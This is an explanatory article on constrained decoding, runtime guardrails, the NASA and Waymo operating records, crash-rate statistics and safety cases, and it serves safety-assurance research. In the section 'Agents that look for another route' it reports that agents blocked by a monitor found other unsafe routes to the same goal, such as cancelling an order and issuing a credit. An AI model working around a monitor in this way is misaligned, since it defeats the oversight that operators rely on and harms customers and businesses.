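A verifier has to analyze what a network computes, so its proofs get harder as networks grow. Constrained decoding avoids this problem because it doesn't require analyzing the network. At each step, a program sets to zero the probability of every token the specification rules out, then scales up the rest so they sum to 1. This works on a model of any size, as long as whoever runs it can change the token probabilities before sampling each token.

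### Looking ahead to avoid dead ends

For many rules, the program can track the output with an *automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence and accepts or rejects it. The pump's ban on 50 needs two states. The automaton starts in an accepting state and stays there until it reads a 50, which moves it permanently to a rejecting state. Rules about nesting, such as matching brackets in program code, need a grammar and a parser because a finite automaton cannot count brackets to an unlimited depth.

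To avoid dead ends, the program works backwards from the accepting states and blocks any token from which it cannot reach one. For example, if a patient may receive only a dose of 10, but the pump's command format allows only 5 or 50 after "bolus", then the word "bolus" breaks no rule, but every way of finishing the command does. A program that checked only whether the text so far had broken the rule would accept "bolus", then have to block both numbers and be unable to continue.

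A length limit creates dead ends too. *TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes the limit into account. It compiles a formula in a version of temporal logic for finite sequences into an automaton, then computes the distance in tokens from each state to the nearest accepting state. In the paper's example, a text must contain the words "cat" and "politician" before it ends. "Cat" takes one token, "politician" three and the end marker one, so the starting state has a distance of 5. Once the text contains "cat", the distance is 4. A state that cannot reach an accepting state has an infinite distance.

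TRIDENT uses these distances in a *beam search*, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the best few after each token. The search drops a candidate if its distance is greater than the number of tokens left. It also raises the scores of tokens that bring the text closer to acceptance, slightly at first and more as the limit approaches, so that the required words don't all come at the end. Finally, it returns the remaining text with the highest probability under the original model.

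Collura and colleagues prove that the search returns a text that satisfies the formula whenever one exists within the length limit. The published pseudocode may not fully guarantee this. It updates the distance only when a word is complete, so a half-written "politician" still counts as four tokens from the end. Near the length limit, the search can therefore block the tokens that would finish the word. This seems to matter little in practice, since all their experiments reached full compliance. A developer can rule out an undetected violation by running the automaton once more on the finished text, which takes little computation.

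Compiling the formula into an automaton is a more serious limit, because the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. A long list of interacting rules may be too large to compile, even though compilation happens only once.

### Compliance without correctness

One of TRIDENT's experiments measures compliance and correctness separately. Collura and colleagues took a standard set of small pictures of clothes and arranged them in sequences that obey rules about dressing. For example, an outfit cannot include both trainers and sandals, and sandals cannot come before trousers. A small image classifier had to name every item in each sequence. The table compares its results with and without TRIDENT, which kept ten candidates:

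| | Classifier alone | With TRIDENT |
|---|---|---|
| Items named correctly | 91.03% | 95.58% |
| Whole sequences named correctly | 64.09% | 80.66% |

Every label sequence that TRIDENT produced satisfied the rules, but about 19% were still wrong. The theorem covers only whether the emitted sequence satisfies the formula, so a sequence that does can still name the wrong clothes, just as "bolus 5" can comply with the ban on 50 and still be the wrong treatment.

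The accuracy gain depends on the rules being true. Every test sequence obeyed them, so any label that broke a rule had to be wrong, and blocking it could only help. If someone in the test data had packed both trainers and sandals, TRIDENT would have had to mislabel at least one item. A system enforces a rule that fails to capture the hazard, or that has exceptions, as reliably as it enforces a good one. This makes the translation errors that Dantas and colleagues report more worrying, because a system will enforce a mistranslated formula perfectly.

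In a second experiment, models had to write a sentence that used several given words in a given order. Llama 8B with TRIDENT complied every time. Without enforcement, OpenAI's models complied in 64.5% (GPT-3.5), 83.3% (GPT-4), 73.9% (GPT-4o) and 99.8% (o1) of cases. Four quality scores measured how closely a sentence matched one written by a person. Llama with TRIDENT scored best on two of them and worst on another.

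The comparison does not isolate the effect of enforcement, because Collura and colleagues give no result for Llama 8B without TRIDENT. o1, a reasoning model from 2024, already followed this kind of rule almost every time without enforcement, so for simple word-order rules, enforcement mainly gives a strong model a guarantee that the rule will be followed. That guarantee could still be worth having, since a failure rate of 0.2% would mean one violation every five days for a pump that issues a hundred commands a day.

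### How blocking changes the probabilities

Blocking tokens also changes how often the model produces each permitted output. When the pump program blocks 50, it scales up whatever can follow the first token. After "set", the permitted numbers 5 and 10 had a total probability of 0.9, so each grows by a ninth. After "bolus", only 5 remains and its probability doubles. The table compares the result with the original model *conditioned* on obeying the rule, which is what one would get by drawing whole commands and discarding every command that contains a 50:

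| Command | Original model | With 50 blocked | Original model, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| set 5 | 0.42 | 0.467 | 0.477 |
| set 10 | 0.21 | 0.233 | 0.239 |
| hold | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.227 |
| bolus 5 | 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.057 |
| any command with 50 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

Blocking gives "bolus 5" a probability of 0.10, against 0.057 under correct conditioning. Let $\alpha_t$ be the total probability of the permitted tokens at step $t$, and $Z$ the probability that the original model obeys the rule, which is 0.88 here. Then for any permitted sequence $y$:

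$$P_{\text{blocked}}(y)=\frac{P(y)}{\prod_t \alpha_t}\qquad\qquad P(y\mid\text{obeys})=\frac{P(y)}{Z}$$

Conditioning divides the probability of every permitted sequence by the same number, so the ratios between them stay the same. *AdapTrack* (2025) uses this as its definition of constrained decoding that respects the model's intent. In the original pump model, "set 5" is 8.4 times as likely as "bolus 5". Conditioning preserves this ratio, but blocking reduces it to 4.7.

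Long outputs can make the distortion much larger. If the permitted probability $\alpha_t$ is only one half at each of five steps, blocking multiplies the sequence's probability by 32. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the accumulated effect a "projection tax", which adds $-\ln\alpha_t$ at every step to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. For the pump, the average tax is 0.143. Most of this is unavoidable, because any model that never writes a 50 differs from the original by at least $-\ln 0.88\approx 0.128$. The remaining 0.015 comes from blocking one token at a time.

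Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give an example in which just over half of the tax is avoidable. A model writes five binary digits at random, under the rule that a string starting with 0 must continue with only zeros. Seventeen strings obey the rule, one starting with 0 and sixteen starting with 1, so correct conditioning gives each a probability of 1/17. With blocking, the first digit is still 0 half the time and four more zeros must follow, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2.

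Conditioning is not obviously the right choice for a hospital. Blocking turns every "bolus 50" into a "bolus 5", which makes sense if the bolus was right and only the amount was wrong. Conditioning discards the whole command and draws again, which makes sense if the 50 is a sign that the rest of the command may be wrong too. If the model produced a large dose because the patient urgently needed one, both replacements could be bad.

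The distortion can also invalidate evidence collected before the constraint was added. Suppose a developer has proved, with a search like BEAVER's, that the original pump model writes "bolus 5" with a probability of at most 0.06. The proof is correct for that model, but the bound no longer holds once the program blocks 50. Developers therefore need to recompute bounds and rerun tests for one property after enforcing another.

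### Estimating the chance of eventual compliance

To get the conditioned probabilities, the program has to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would go on to obey the rule after that token. In the pump example, this chance is 0.9 after "set", 1 after "hold" and 0.5 after "bolus". The products are 0.63, 0.20 and 0.05. Dividing them by their total of 0.88 gives the correct first-token probabilities, which are 0.716, 0.227 and 0.057. Blocking 50 at the second step then gives the last column of the table above.

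For a real model, nobody can compute this chance exactly, because it is a sum over all possible continuations. Drawing whole outputs and discarding those that violate the constraint avoids the calculation. This is quick when most outputs comply. In the pump example, it would take an average of 1.14 draws per command. If only one output in 10,000 complies, it takes an average of 10,000 draws.

*Grammar-aligned sampling* uses the outputs drawn so far to estimate the chance that a prefix will lead to a permitted output. Its best-known algorithm, ASAp, starts by assuming that every prefix will. Each time it draws an output, it records the probability of the tokens it blocked and lowers its estimates for the prefixes along the way. On the pump, all later draws are exact once ASAp has drawn one command starting with "set" and one starting with "bolus", although it may take about ten commands before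 the first "bolus" appears. A language model has far more branches, and according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge.

Other methods have the same target. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of partial outputs and periodically replaces the unpromising ones with copies of the promising ones. Markov chain Monte Carlo repeatedly cuts a finished output at some point and rewrites the rest. *TreeCoder* (2025) notes that all these methods converge to the correct distribution but trade off speed and memory differently. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) accept some distortion of the distribution in return for much less computation. They report task results comparable to those of methods without distortion.

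A *tractable companion model* avoids repeated sampling. The idea is to train a second, much simpler model to imitate the language model, and to choose a type of model for which the chance of eventual compliance is easy to compute. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, do this with Ctrl-G, a method developed at UCLA. The companion is a *hidden Markov model*, which moves randomly between a fixed number of internal states and writes one token in each. Ctrl-G works as follows:

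1. Draw texts from the language model and train the companion on them. This happens once, whatever rules come later.
2. Write the rule as an automaton.
3. Work backwards from the length limit. For each number of tokens left, each state of the companion and each state of the automaton, compute the probability that the companion's text will end in an accepting state.
4. During generation, multiply the language model's probability for each token by the companion's estimate of eventual compliance, and draw from the result.

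The third step is feasible because the companion's future depends only on its current state. For a text of $n$ tokens, a companion with $h$ states and an automaton with $m$ transitions, computing time grows in proportion to $nmh^2$.

The companion only roughly imitates the language model, but its errors affect which permitted output is chosen, not whether it complies. If the companion put the chance of compliance after "bolus" at 0.6 instead of 0.5, the probability of "bolus 5" would rise from 0.057 to 0.067, and a 50 would still be impossible. Tokens that lead to a dead end always get an estimate of zero because the sum includes none of their continuations.

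Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rule that a sentence must end with "in the park". A tool that only blocks tokens produced a garbled sentence with the phrase added after a full stop. Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park". The blocking tool did not steer the sentence towards a park until it ran out of space, whereas Ctrl-G favoured words that made the required ending likely.

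On CommonGen, a benchmark in which a model has to write a sentence containing three to five given words, Ctrl-G included all of them every time. FUDGE, an earlier method that steers generation with a trained classifier, did so 47.0% of the time. In a story-editing test, human judges assessed whether the text was both fluent and compliant with the constraints. A 7-billion-parameter model with Ctrl-G beat GPT-4 by over 30% on this measure, and GPT-4's text got worse as the constraints became more complex.

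Collura and colleagues compared TRIDENT with Ctrl-G on CommonGen, using the same version of GPT-2. Both methods satisfied the constraints every time, and TRIDENT was 4.7 times as fast with 4 candidates and 1.3 times as fast with 128. The quality scores are hard to interpret. TRIDENT scored 47.9 on BLEU-4, which counts four-word sequences shared with human sentences, against 32.1 for Ctrl-G, but it scored slightly lower on CIDEr, which also counts shared word sequences. The Ctrl-G scores come from its developers' own paper, so a difference in scoring software could explain part of the gap. TRIDENT is designed to find the most probable permitted text, so it would answer "set 5" to every pump request, while Ctrl-G is designed to preserve the model's variety.

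### A cheap correction and its tests

Özgü and colleagues, also at UCLA, train a much smaller helper called SHIM. Blocking tools track where an output is in a grammar, such as whether a bracket is open or which operator names could still complete the letters "bv". SHIM uses this information and the candidate token to predict the chance that the finished output will obey the grammar. It learns from 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar, and fitting takes at most five minutes. SHIM only adjusts the probabilities of tokens that the blocking tool permits, so compliance doesn't depend on SHIM.

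They tested SHIM with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. The table gives the average divergence from the correctly conditioned distribution, where zero is perfect, and the average time per output:

| Method | Average divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking only | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

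The logistic regression ran faster than blocking alone, probably because it avoided choices that force the model into long formulas. It had a lower divergence than blocking on 12 of the 14 grammars.

ASAp did worse than plain blocking on 11 of the 14, although it is meant to correct the distortion that blocking causes. The likely reason is that Özgü and colleagues stopped it at 100 samples per grammar because it was so slow. The result is therefore evidence that ASAp is slow, but little evidence of how accurate it becomes with more samples. On a full grammar for SQL, a database query language, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one sample, while SHIM took 3 to 4 seconds.

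The divergence measure is also incomplete because it covers only permitted outputs that appeared among 1,000 draws from the unconstrained model. The score would not change if blocking gave a large probability to a formula that the model almost never writes on its own, which is the kind of distortion the string 00000 illustrates. The evidence outside binary formulas is limited, since the SQL test had four queries and blocking alone was best on one.

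### Reasoning under a strict grammar

A rule can also prevent a model from writing the intermediate steps it needs to reach an answer. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the problem of deciding whether one point in a network of one-way streets can be reached from another. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer in a single forward pass, which has a fixed number of layers and so a fixed number of consecutive steps, however large the street map is. The paper proves that no such model can solve the problem for maps of every size, unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe to be different are in fact the same. A model that can write intermediate steps can solve it, because each token gives it another forward pass and a place to store partial results.

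The theorem applies to grammars with a finite list of short answers, so it does not mean that every constraint weakens reasoning. A ban on the token 50, for example, still lets the model write out intermediate steps.

The remedy is to let the model reason freely and apply the grammar only to the final answer. CRANE switches the grammar on when the model begins a marked answer and off when the answer ends. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a question about the price of hiring a vehicle when the first few hours are free. Under a strict grammar, the model wrote a valid formula that gave the wrong price. Without a grammar, it reasoned first and wrote a nearly correct formula, but made a syntax error. With CRANE, the formula was both valid and correct. On benchmarks of symbolic mathematics and logic, CRANE improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

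Banerjee and colleagues study rules about format, for which unconstrained reasoning does no harm. For rules about content, whether it does harm depends on who or what reads the reasoning. If the pump reads only the marked command, the model can safely mention 50 in its reasoning. But if the rule forbids revealing an email address and the user can read the reasoning, the model could leak the address there, because CRANE leaves that part unconstrained. A developer would have to hide the reasoning or enforce the rule there as well.

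Constraints also lower accuracy when they do not match how a model divides text into tokens. A grammar might force a model to write a bracket and a name as two tokens when it nearly always writes them as one. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) finds that such mismatches can significantly reduce accuracy and proposes an algorithm that lets tokens cross the grammar's boundaries. A constraint that fits the task well can help. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that a well-matched constraint improved the code of Gemma-2-2B more than that of the much larger Qwen-2.5-32B.

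Getting closer to the conditioned distribution does not always improve the answers. *GrammarRL* (2026) compares greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, with sampling methods that draw ten outputs. On the Gloss task, no sampling method was meaningfully better than greedy decoding, and a version of sequential Monte Carlo scored 0.236 against greedy decoding's 0.339. GrammarRL instead trains a 1-billion-parameter model to work under the grammar, and this model scored 0.554 to 0.559 with a single greedy pass. One explanation is that conditioning preserves the model's relative probabilities of valid outputs, so it cannot help much if those probabilities were poor. Training can improve them, but it produces a new model to which earlier test results no longer apply.

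### Agents that look for another route

An AI agent outputs a series of actions, such as changing a booking or moving an object, and a runtime monitor can block each one before it takes effect. Dantas and colleagues review several experiments with such monitors. In one study of household agents, monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%.

Counting blocked actions can give a misleading picture of the whole task, so Dantas and colleagues recommend the *safe success rate*, the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking the safety rule. In a study of agents that carry out customer transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the safe success rate stayed below 5%. When blocked, the agents found other unsafe routes to the same goal. For instance, an agent that may not issue a refund directly might cancel the order and create a credit instead.

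Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a monitor that works most of the time will miss an unsafe action. If the monitor caught each unsafe action with probability 0.94, independently of the others, it would catch ten out of ten only 54% of the time.

The survey calls this loss of task success the "verifier tax". The finding comes from one study that nobody has replicated, so the size of the effect could be very different elsewhere. Dantas and colleagues give the lowest certainty grade to seven of their nine main claims, most of which rest on one or two studies. The mechanism is still plausible, because a monitor that judges single actions, like a decoder that checks single tokens, can allow every step and still leave no safe way to finish.

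### When refusing to act is unsafe

Most of these systems treat refusal as the safe fallback. The toy pump can always write "hold", but for a patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug, holding could be the most dangerous command available. A driving agent has no neutral option, because if the guardrail rejects its next action without replacing it, a car travelling at 20 metres per second continues at that speed.

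Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that guardrails should replace a risky action with a safe one. They borrow the approach from control theory, where a state counts as safe only if some course of action from it still avoids failure. Suppose a car needs 40 metres to stop. Once an obstacle is 35 metres ahead, braking alone cannot prevent a collision, so the guardrail has to brake earlier or steer. Barrier functions apply a similar idea to the sampling steps of a motion planner, but this guardrail has to account for what happens in the world after each action.

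This is the same dead-end problem, except that physical or financial consequences, rather than an automaton, determine what counts as a dead end. TRIDENT can compute the distance to acceptance exactly because it has the complete automaton. Nobody has a complete description of traffic or a market, so Pandya and colleagues train the guardrail by reinforcement learning, using the AI model's internal representation of the situation. The guardrail monitors actions as they come, corrects risky ones, and can be fitted to any model.

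In simulated driving and online trading, they report that the guardrail reliably kept language-model agents from collisions and bankruptcy without hurting task performance. These simulation results do not provide the guarantee that an automaton does. A learned guardrail can misjudge a situation its training did not cover and replace a harmless action with a dangerous one. A blocking system with a safe fallback cannot make that mistake, so the better choice depends on whether the application has such a fallback.

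## Records from systems in operation

Pandya and colleagues tested their guardrail in simulators. NASA, the US space agency, and Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, have sent real vehicles along routes that generative models proposed, with checks on the routes before the vehicles followed them. Their records cover hazards that a simulator may leave out, but they describe the combined performance of the model, checks, vehicle and staff.

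### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove routes that a generative model had planned. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer the rover in real time. Human planners normally study the terrain and lay out *waypoints*, fixed locations where the rover takes up new instructions, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Mistakes can end a mission. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

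NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used Claude, an Anthropic model that can read images as well as text, to plan these drives. Claude used orbital photographs and slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples and to generate a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the model built the path from ten-metre segments, revised its own draft and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format developed for an earlier Mars mission.

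JPL's engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars. NASA says this was to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic describes a broader check that also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards along the route. The difference affects how much the simulation proves, because a plan can be compatible with the software and still lead the rover into soft sand.

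People also changed the plan, although NASA's announcement describes a route made "without the input of human route planners". According to the caption of NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*, the mission's drivers determined the start of the second drive themselves, using images the rover had taken of the ground ahead. Anthropic reports that engineers needed to make only minor changes. In one narrow corridor, the drivers divided the route more finely than the model had, using ground-level images that the model had not seen and that showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. NASA's two accounts do not mention this change, so the only source for it is Anthropic, which made the model.

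The last check was on the Perseverance rover, whose self-driving software may choose a path between waypoints only inside "keep-in zones" marked on the map. Within those limits, the rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) records that the second drive took two and a half hours and that the rover's actual track closely followed the planned one.

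It is hard to say how much the model contributed to this success. The rover's navigation software, ENav, maps the ground with stereo cameras and finds geometrically safe paths. It had already driven most of Perseverance's journey, according to *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026). If the model had placed a waypoint just beyond a boulder, ENav might well have steered around the boulder. ENav is less able to handle sand, because a purely geometric planner does not account for wheel slip. The engineers' correction at the ripples concerned this hazard, which makes it more interesting than the 456 metres of uneventful driving.

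Two successful drives are also little evidence. Under the zero-failure rule, they exclude only failure rates above 78%, as do the two robot demonstrations by Nath and colleagues. JPL could learn much more without risking the rover by having the model plan a few hundred past routes, running the unedited plans through the digital twin and counting the flaws that drivers find. The engineers estimate that the model will halve planning time. This is an estimate of labour, and the saving will be smaller if every plan still needs a careful review.

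### Waymo's generator and its validation layer

A Waymo car needs a new trajectory many times a minute, too often for an expert to review each one, so software has to do the checking. Waymo explained in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) that it trains large "teacher" models to generate action sequences and uses them to train smaller models that run on the car. A separate onboard layer then verifies the generative model's trajectories. Waymo (2026) described this layer as independent and AI-based, and said that it monitors every trajectory the driving system proposes. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, said the checks are needed because even the best models still hallucinate.

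These statements show that a generative model proposes trajectories and that something else checks them, but not that the model in the cars generates a trajectory one token at a time, as a language model would. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke presents Waymo research that treats trajectories as sentences in a vocabulary of movements. That research was about forecasting how road users will move, and it doesn't prove that the cars in operation use the same design.

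"Verifies" also has a weaker meaning here than in the mathematical proofs of earlier sections, because an AI-based checker is a learned detector and can make mistakes. The checker may also be only partly independent of the system it checks. A passage from Waymo's December 2025 post, reproduced in the forum thread *AI driver learns in simulated environments*, describes a single component that predicts other road users' behaviour, generates the car's trajectories and produces signals for validating them. If that component predicts a bus's movement incorrectly, the same error could affect both the proposed trajectory and the check.

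Crash records cannot show how much the checker contributes to safety. Suppose one company's model proposes a dangerous trajectory every 10,000 miles and its checker catches 99% of them. Another company's model does so every 100,000 miles, and its checker catches 90%. Both fleets execute one dangerous trajectory per million miles. To tell the fleets apart, an outsider would need to know how often each checker rejects a proposal and how many of the proposals it accepts are dangerous.

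### Crash rates against human drivers

The latest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel and compares eleven types of crash separately. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and state figures for miles driven. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark. Human Progress reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer involving pedestrians.

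Such benchmarks are hard to build because people do not report every minor collision to the police, while driverless companies must report far more of theirs to regulators. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, addressed this problem in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers reviewed 736 crashes on public roads involving several companies' automated cars and judged only 22% serious enough to appear in police records. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places and period.

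Allowing for chance, the count of 64 crashes has a 95% interval of about 49 to 82, so the reduction could be anywhere from 59% to 75% even if the rest of the comparison is right. The difference is still large, and an organization outside Waymo found it.

The choice of benchmark can affect a safety comparison more than chance does. In Waymo's figures, the human rate of crashes with serious injuries or worse is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. A company that compared its cars with a single average for all cities could improve its result by moving cars from San Francisco to Phoenix, without changing how they drive. Comparing city by city avoids this problem but requires enough miles in each city. Waymo left Atlanta out of one edition of its charts because the mileage there was too small for statistical significance.

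### A clear rule about school buses

Atlanta is also where a different kind of problem came to the attention of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. In Texas, for example, drivers have to stop and remain stopped while those signals are active. The core of the rule is a safety property that fits on one line:

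$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{signals active}\rightarrow\neg\,\text{car passes the bus})$$

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front, close to children getting off, and continued past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The agency noted in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week, and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

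Waymo explained the cause that December in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the regulator, NHTSA, published. The driving system includes features that keep cars from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. These features had been in place for some time without causing this problem, but a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, the system could treat a car that was correctly yielding to a school bus as an obstruction, and drive it on to clear the road.

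The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of twelve related citations and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, it installed a fix on all affected cars that prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of its way.

This failure shows why developers have to repeat old tests after changing a part that seems unrelated. Waymo does not mention the validation layer in the recall report, so an outsider cannot tell whether the layer lacked the school-bus rule or accepted the same mistaken judgement that the car was obstructing the bus.

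Violations continued after the fix. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus that was picking up children. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance centre. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The account is preliminary, and the board has not yet determined the probable cause.

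The two failures call for different remedies. In the autumn, the software gave the wrong priority to a rule about buses. In January, the immediate error came from an employee acting as the detector. The employee's answer made the program treat "signals active" as false, so neither perfect enforcement of the formula above nor a change in the order of priorities would have kept the car from going.

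Counts of violations are harder to interpret than the individual cases. Topka (2025), writing to Waymo on NHTSA's behalf in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, said the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents by 24 November 2025. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. By the time the safety board opened its investigation in January, there had been two dozen or more incidents in Austin, at least four of them since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

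NHTSA later opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. This proves that the cars still broke the rule, but not that the fix was useless, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix was much longer and the fleet was driving more miles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March 2026. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and some violations lead to no citation, including the first event in Waymo's recall report.

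Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that the company was confident its cars outperform human drivers around school buses, and said that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus. The claim may well be true, but testing it requires knowing how often each group encountered a stopped bus. Waymo says only that its cars have thousands of such encounters a week across the country.

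With exact counts, Waymo could show with 95% confidence that its cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000 after about 30,000 encounters without a violation. At 3,000 encounters a week, that would take ten weeks of term time. Comparing crash rates can't replace this test, because it would have missed all twelve cases in the recall report, none of which involved a collision.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

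Fatal crashes are much rarer than encounters with school buses, so claims about them take far more driving. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. This is a round number chosen for the calculation, and a fair comparison would need the rate for the same cities and types of road. If fatal crashes occur independently at a constant rate, the zero-failure rule applies with miles in place of trials. Write $\lambda$ for the human rate per mile. A fleet can then claim a lower rate, with 95% confidence, after driving $m$ miles without a fatal crash:

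$$m\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}=3\times 100\text{ million}=300\text{ million miles}$$

Any fatal crash along the way raises the requirement. The table gives the distance at which a fleet could make the same claim with 95% confidence, and how long this would take at four million miles a week, the pace that EVwire reports for Waymo in spring 2026:

| Fatal crashes observed | Miles needed | Weeks of driving |
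|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million | 75 |
| 1 | 474 million | 119 |
| 2 | 630 million | 157 |
| 3 | 775 million | 194 |

A fleet with half the human rate of fatal crashes would probably fail the shortest of these tests, which requires 300 million miles without a fatal crash. It would average 1.5 fatal crashes over that distance and have only a 22% chance of having none. Showing that a fleet is ten times as safe as human drivers would take three billion miles without a fatal crash, or more than fourteen years at Waymo's pace.

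Waymo reported over 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than its benchmark predicts. EVwire gives the difference as 45 crashes, which implies about 48 expected crashes and three actual ones. That difference is far too large to be luck, but it covers serious injuries and deaths together. At most about three of the crashes can have been fatal. If none were, the 95% upper limit would be 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and if three were, it would be 3.5. Both limits are above the assumed human rate of one, so on that assumption, direct counting up to March 2026 could not yet show that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers.

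One way around the shortage is to draw conclusions from more common crashes. If Waymo's cars have far fewer serious injuries, they probably have fewer deaths as well. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the deadliest situations for a driverless car resemble those behind its other crashes. Two recalls in 2026 give some reason for caution. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road. Another NHTSA recall notice covers cars that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy for the second problem. Both situations are uncommon, so a fleet can drive many safe miles before its record provides much evidence about them.

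The calculation also treats every mile as evidence about the same driver, although Waymo keeps changing the software. The release that caused the school-bus problem appeared on 20 August 2025, and its replacement began to go out eleven weeks later, on 5 November. At two million miles a week, the whole fleet would have driven about 22 million miles in that time. Even with no fatal crashes, that distance could only have shown that the release's fatal-crash rate was below about 14 per 100 million miles. Combining miles from many releases gives a larger sample, but this works only if each release is at least as safe as the ones before it, and the August release was less safe around school buses.

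## How assurance is argued for mission-critical use

Waymo's operating record is not yet enough to determine how its fleet's fatal crash rate compares with that of human drivers, and a search, a sample or a proof covers only part of a system. Anyone who approves a mission-critical use therefore needs a safety case, which is an argument that connects the pieces of evidence and makes clear what each one does not establish.

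### The parts of a safety case

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. They quote a definition that requires the case to establish that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The top claim therefore specifies a use and a setting as well as a system. The narrower sub-claims beneath it should together make the top claim true. Each sub-claim rests on evidence, and the case lists the assumptions the evidence depends on. Engineers often draw the case as a diagram, for example in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses a different shape for each kind of element.

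A safety case also has to include the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for attaching evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A model's failure on a set of hacking tests supports that claim only if the tests were hard enough and attackers could not get more capability out of the model than the testers did. Either assumption could be wrong, and a reviewer can challenge it only if it is written down.

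In industries that use safety cases, work on the case begins with the design and continues until the system is withdrawn. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development. Tests such as firing birds into an engine are one part of the argument.

### A case for the pump assistant

Suppose a hospital wants to use the toy pump model on a ward. The top claim might be: "The assistant is acceptably safe for giving this drug to adults weighing 50 to 120 kilograms, on a ward where a nurse can reach the bed within two minutes." The table gives five sub-claims. All the results are invented, apart from the 12% worked out earlier for one patient record:

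| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The written rules cover every serious hazard | Review by nurses, pharmacists and engineers | The reviewers thought of everything |
| The model proposes a 50 in fewer than 15% of commands | Search: exactly 12% for one patient record. Sampling: 120 violations from 1,000 random records, so at most about 14% | Future records resemble the sampled ones |
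| No 50 reaches the pump | Enforcement experiment: 10,000 commands with blocking switched on, and no 50 released | The detector recognises every 50 |
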